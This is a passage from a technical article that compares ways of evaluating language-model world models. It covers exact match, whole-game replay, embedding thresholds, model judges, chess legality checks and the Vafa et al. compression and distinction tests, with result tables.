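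| Exact match | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 45.20% | 40.68% | 0.36% | 56.59% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.09% | 13.06% | 9.20% | 46.12% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.13% | 49.44% | 44.27% | 65.90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.73% | 56.83% | 17.70% | 58.80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.04% | 73.08% | 49.12% | 56.65% | 0% |
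| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.87% | 98.60% | 70.60% | 79.05% | 48.90% |

Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 41%. GPT-5 probably phrased its answers differently rather than knowing less about science experiments, and three examples were enough to correct much of the phrasing. Here exact match has the opposite fault to the constrained test, because it counts answers as wrong for wording that the mask would have fixed.

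Fine-tuning nearly solved ALFWorld and SciWorld, at least for games like those in the training data. The model learned from 40,000 playthroughs of each, and its prompt fully described the starting state, including things the player couldn't yet see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The TextWorld prompt had no such description. Li and colleagues also regard exact match as a lower bound on accuracy for TextWorld, because correct predictions can be worded differently.

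### Playing whole games inside the model

They then let agents play entire games inside the fine-tuned world model. Afterwards they replayed each agent's actions in the real environment to see whether the plan worked there. These are the averages for seven agents:

| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the real environment | 61.51% | 45.43% | 99.47% | 30.17% |
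| Success inside the world model | 58.16% | 42.10% | 99.92% | 21.79% |
| Success when replayed in the real environment | 59.19% | 41.13% | 91.58% | 20.13% |
| Consistency ratio | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The consistency ratio divides success on replay by success in the real environment. It is much higher in TextWorld than in WebShop, although the model's exact match is lower in TextWorld.

Wang and colleagues estimated how errors accumulate by multiplying the accuracy of each step. At 59.9% per step, they expected fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations to be correct. The same calculation for TextWorld gives 0.706¹⁰, or about 3%, yet most of the replayed plans worked. Many mismatches must have been differences in wording or details that didn't affect the task. Multiplying exact-match scores is therefore a poor way to predict whether a plan will succeed.

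Success inside the world model can be misleading, though. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game inside it, but only 69% of those plans worked on replay. The ratio also compares two success rates that need not come from the same games, and it can exceed 1. For GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld, a world model built on Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 1.27, which is consistent with 19 successes on replay and 15 in real play out of 195 tasks.

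WebShop was harder because the model had to invent search results. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio also depended on the training data. A SciWorld model trained only on GPT-4o's games had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, while one trained on an equal number of games from four agents had 0.81. So a world model can be accurate for the actions one agent tends to take but unreliable for another's.

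### Similarity thresholds and model judges

In ALFWorld, the player might arrive at a countertop and see "butterknife 2" and "soapbottle 1". No model could guess those numbers for a countertop it hasn't seen, so exact match would reject even an excellent prediction. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses a similarity threshold instead. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, E, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the prediction and the true next state is

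distance = 1 − cos(E(prediction), E(true next state))

During training, a prediction counts as correct if the embedding distance is below 0.2 in ALFWorld, or below 0.4 for customers' replies in τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. Embeddings barely change when a structured tool response lacks one field, so the researchers score those responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

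A published example shows what similarity can miss. The task is to put a knife on a side table, and the model predicts that the countertop has a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has no knife, only two butter knives, which ALFWorld treats as a different object. The model predicts the right sort of things for a kitchen counter, but the knife that the task needs isn't there.

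The researchers also tried a large language model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. Its prompt contained the current state, the action, the prediction and the true next state, and told it to give 1 if the prediction had all the important information for the task and 0 otherwise. The judge gave 1 to a prediction that named no objects and stated only that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop or anything special about it.

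They then used each score as a training reward. Before training, the agent completed 13.0% of ALFWorld tasks. After training, it completed 32.6% with the similarity threshold, 14.5% with the yes-or-no judge, and 3.6% with a judge that could give partial credit. A judge's errors matter more in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Still, a judge that accepts an empty prediction would also overrate a vague model in a test.

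To check the similarity scores, the researchers hired two people to label 400 predictions without knowing which model had written them. A prediction counted as correct only if it contained everything critical to the task. On 25 examples that both people labeled, their agreement was 0.83 as measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in the same way as for top-k accuracy. If the two labels were about equally common, the annotators disagreed on about two of the 25 examples.

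| Correct predictions | Similarity score | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, before training | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| ALFWorld, after training | 76.2% | 67.0% |
| τ²-Bench, before training | 18.9% | 13.0% |
| τ²-Bench, after training | 73.8% | 61.0% |

The improvement is clearly real, but the automatic score is 6 to 13 points too high. The two columns come from different numbers of predictions, 512 and 100 per cell, and the comparison doesn't show how often the threshold and the annotators agreed on the same prediction. No one compared the Qwen judge's labels with the annotators' labels either.

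Other recent work breaks the judgement into smaller parts. Zhang and colleagues convert both texts into facts, such as "fridge 1 is open" and "apple 1 is in fridge 1", and compare those. *MemWM* (2026) checks whether a prediction preserves the facts that matter for behaviour. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a judge rate predictions on five dimensions against the real observation, in seven domains including terminals and Android phones. It adds rule-based checks for whatever a program can verify. Predicted-state matching, the test described for web agents, also discourages vague predictions, because they fit both pages equally well.

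### Judging a state by what can follow

When the rules are known, a program can score a freely written state without a judge. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and had it write out the resulting position. They then played random legal moves from the predicted position and counted how often the same moves were legal in the true one.

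Checking whether move sequences from the model's position are legal in the true position catches errors that ordinary similarity measures miss. Removing a king changes only one of 64 squares, so the board is still 98% correct, but the position makes no sense. On 10,000 real games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, the chance that a four-move sequence from GPT-4o's position was legal in the true one fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest.

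### Valid turns on a map that doesn't exist

A model can also predict each next step accurately without representing the world consistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "East" and "North". The most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

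They then reconstructed the street map implied by one model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

Their tests treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a set of states with fixed rules for which symbols are allowed in each state and which state each symbol leads to. In a simplified version of their example, a board has two columns, left and right, each with room for two disks. A move, L or R, drops a disk into the left or right column. The state is the number of disks in each column.

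After a single L or a single R, both moves are legal, so looking one move ahead can't tell these states apart. The difference appears two moves ahead, because RR is legal after L but not after R. A model that gives both moves a probability of one half would pass the one-step check in both states without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues calculate that on a board with seven columns of 1,000 rows, a model that likewise gives every move equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

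Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. For the sequences L and R, the continuations legal only after L are RR, LRR and RLR. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after L and rejects after R. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real. The model that accepts everything has a recall of 0.

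The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL. The same continuations should be legal after both, so any difference in what the model accepts is an error. In the taxi experiments, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 0.01.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
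|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models have the same one-step score, but they behave very differently when forced off their route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its trips with legal directions, while the model trained on random routes completed all of its trips.

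Similar gaps appeared in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it was given when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21. When two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about what was still possible.

### Which part of the criticism applies to top-k accuracy

The one-step check that Vafa and colleagues criticise tests whether an output is legal. Top-k accuracy measures how often the state that followed is among the k legal states the model ranks highest, so a model can't do well just by knowing which states are legal. A model that gives every legal state the same probability would score at chance if the test breaks ties fairly.

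Other parts of the criticism do apply. The taxi models had to infer their location from the turns so far, whereas the Statistician in WorldLLM received a description of the room at every step, so its score can't show whether it could keep track of the room by itself.

The short next-state lines make this worse. When the potato grows, one portion of water and one of the two potato seeds disappear, but the game prints only "The objects transform into the potato". A model could rank that line first and still lose track of the second seed. The mistake would appear only when the player later tried to water that seed.

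Top-3 accuracy is also a poor guide to longer predictions, because a simulation normally continues from only one state at each step. If top-1 accuracy is 94% and mistakes are independent, ten steps in a row are correct 54% of the time. Top-3 accuracy doesn't allow this estimate, and keeping three states at every step would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences after ten steps.

To adapt the compression test to ranking, an experimenter could replace the room's description with its starting state and a list of actions. Walking to the cow and then to the water should leave the player in the same state as walking straight to the water. If the model ranks the next states differently after these two histories, its ranking depends on the route as well as the current state.

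### What each test costs

| Test | Token probabilities | Rules or a simulator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy on valid next states | Needed | Needed to list the candidates | Scoring several short texts per transition |
| Exact match | Not needed | Not needed | One generated text per transition |
| Similarity threshold | Not needed | Not needed | An embedding model and a threshold that suits the texts |
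| Model judge | Not needed | Not needed | A large model's time, and people to check its labels |
| Replaying whole games | Not needed | A resettable environment | Playing each game in the model and again outside it |
| Legal continuations, as in chess | Not needed | Executable rules | Hundreds of random sequences per state |
| Compression and distinction | Needed, unless the model can answer questions about what is allowed | Rules that fit a finite automaton | Many continuations for each pair of sequences |

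The tests that need no rules also need recorded transitions, but those are easy to collect wherever an agent is already in use. These tests are therefore the only practical choice for most websites and conversations.

In a small game, the top-k test already requires most of the tools needed to test free generation and longer sequences. The program that lists the valid lines in Playground-Text can also check whether a freely written line is among them, and the game can replay a plan. One free prediction per transition would be enough to estimate how often the model writes an invalid line, and would take about as much compute as scoring one more candidate.
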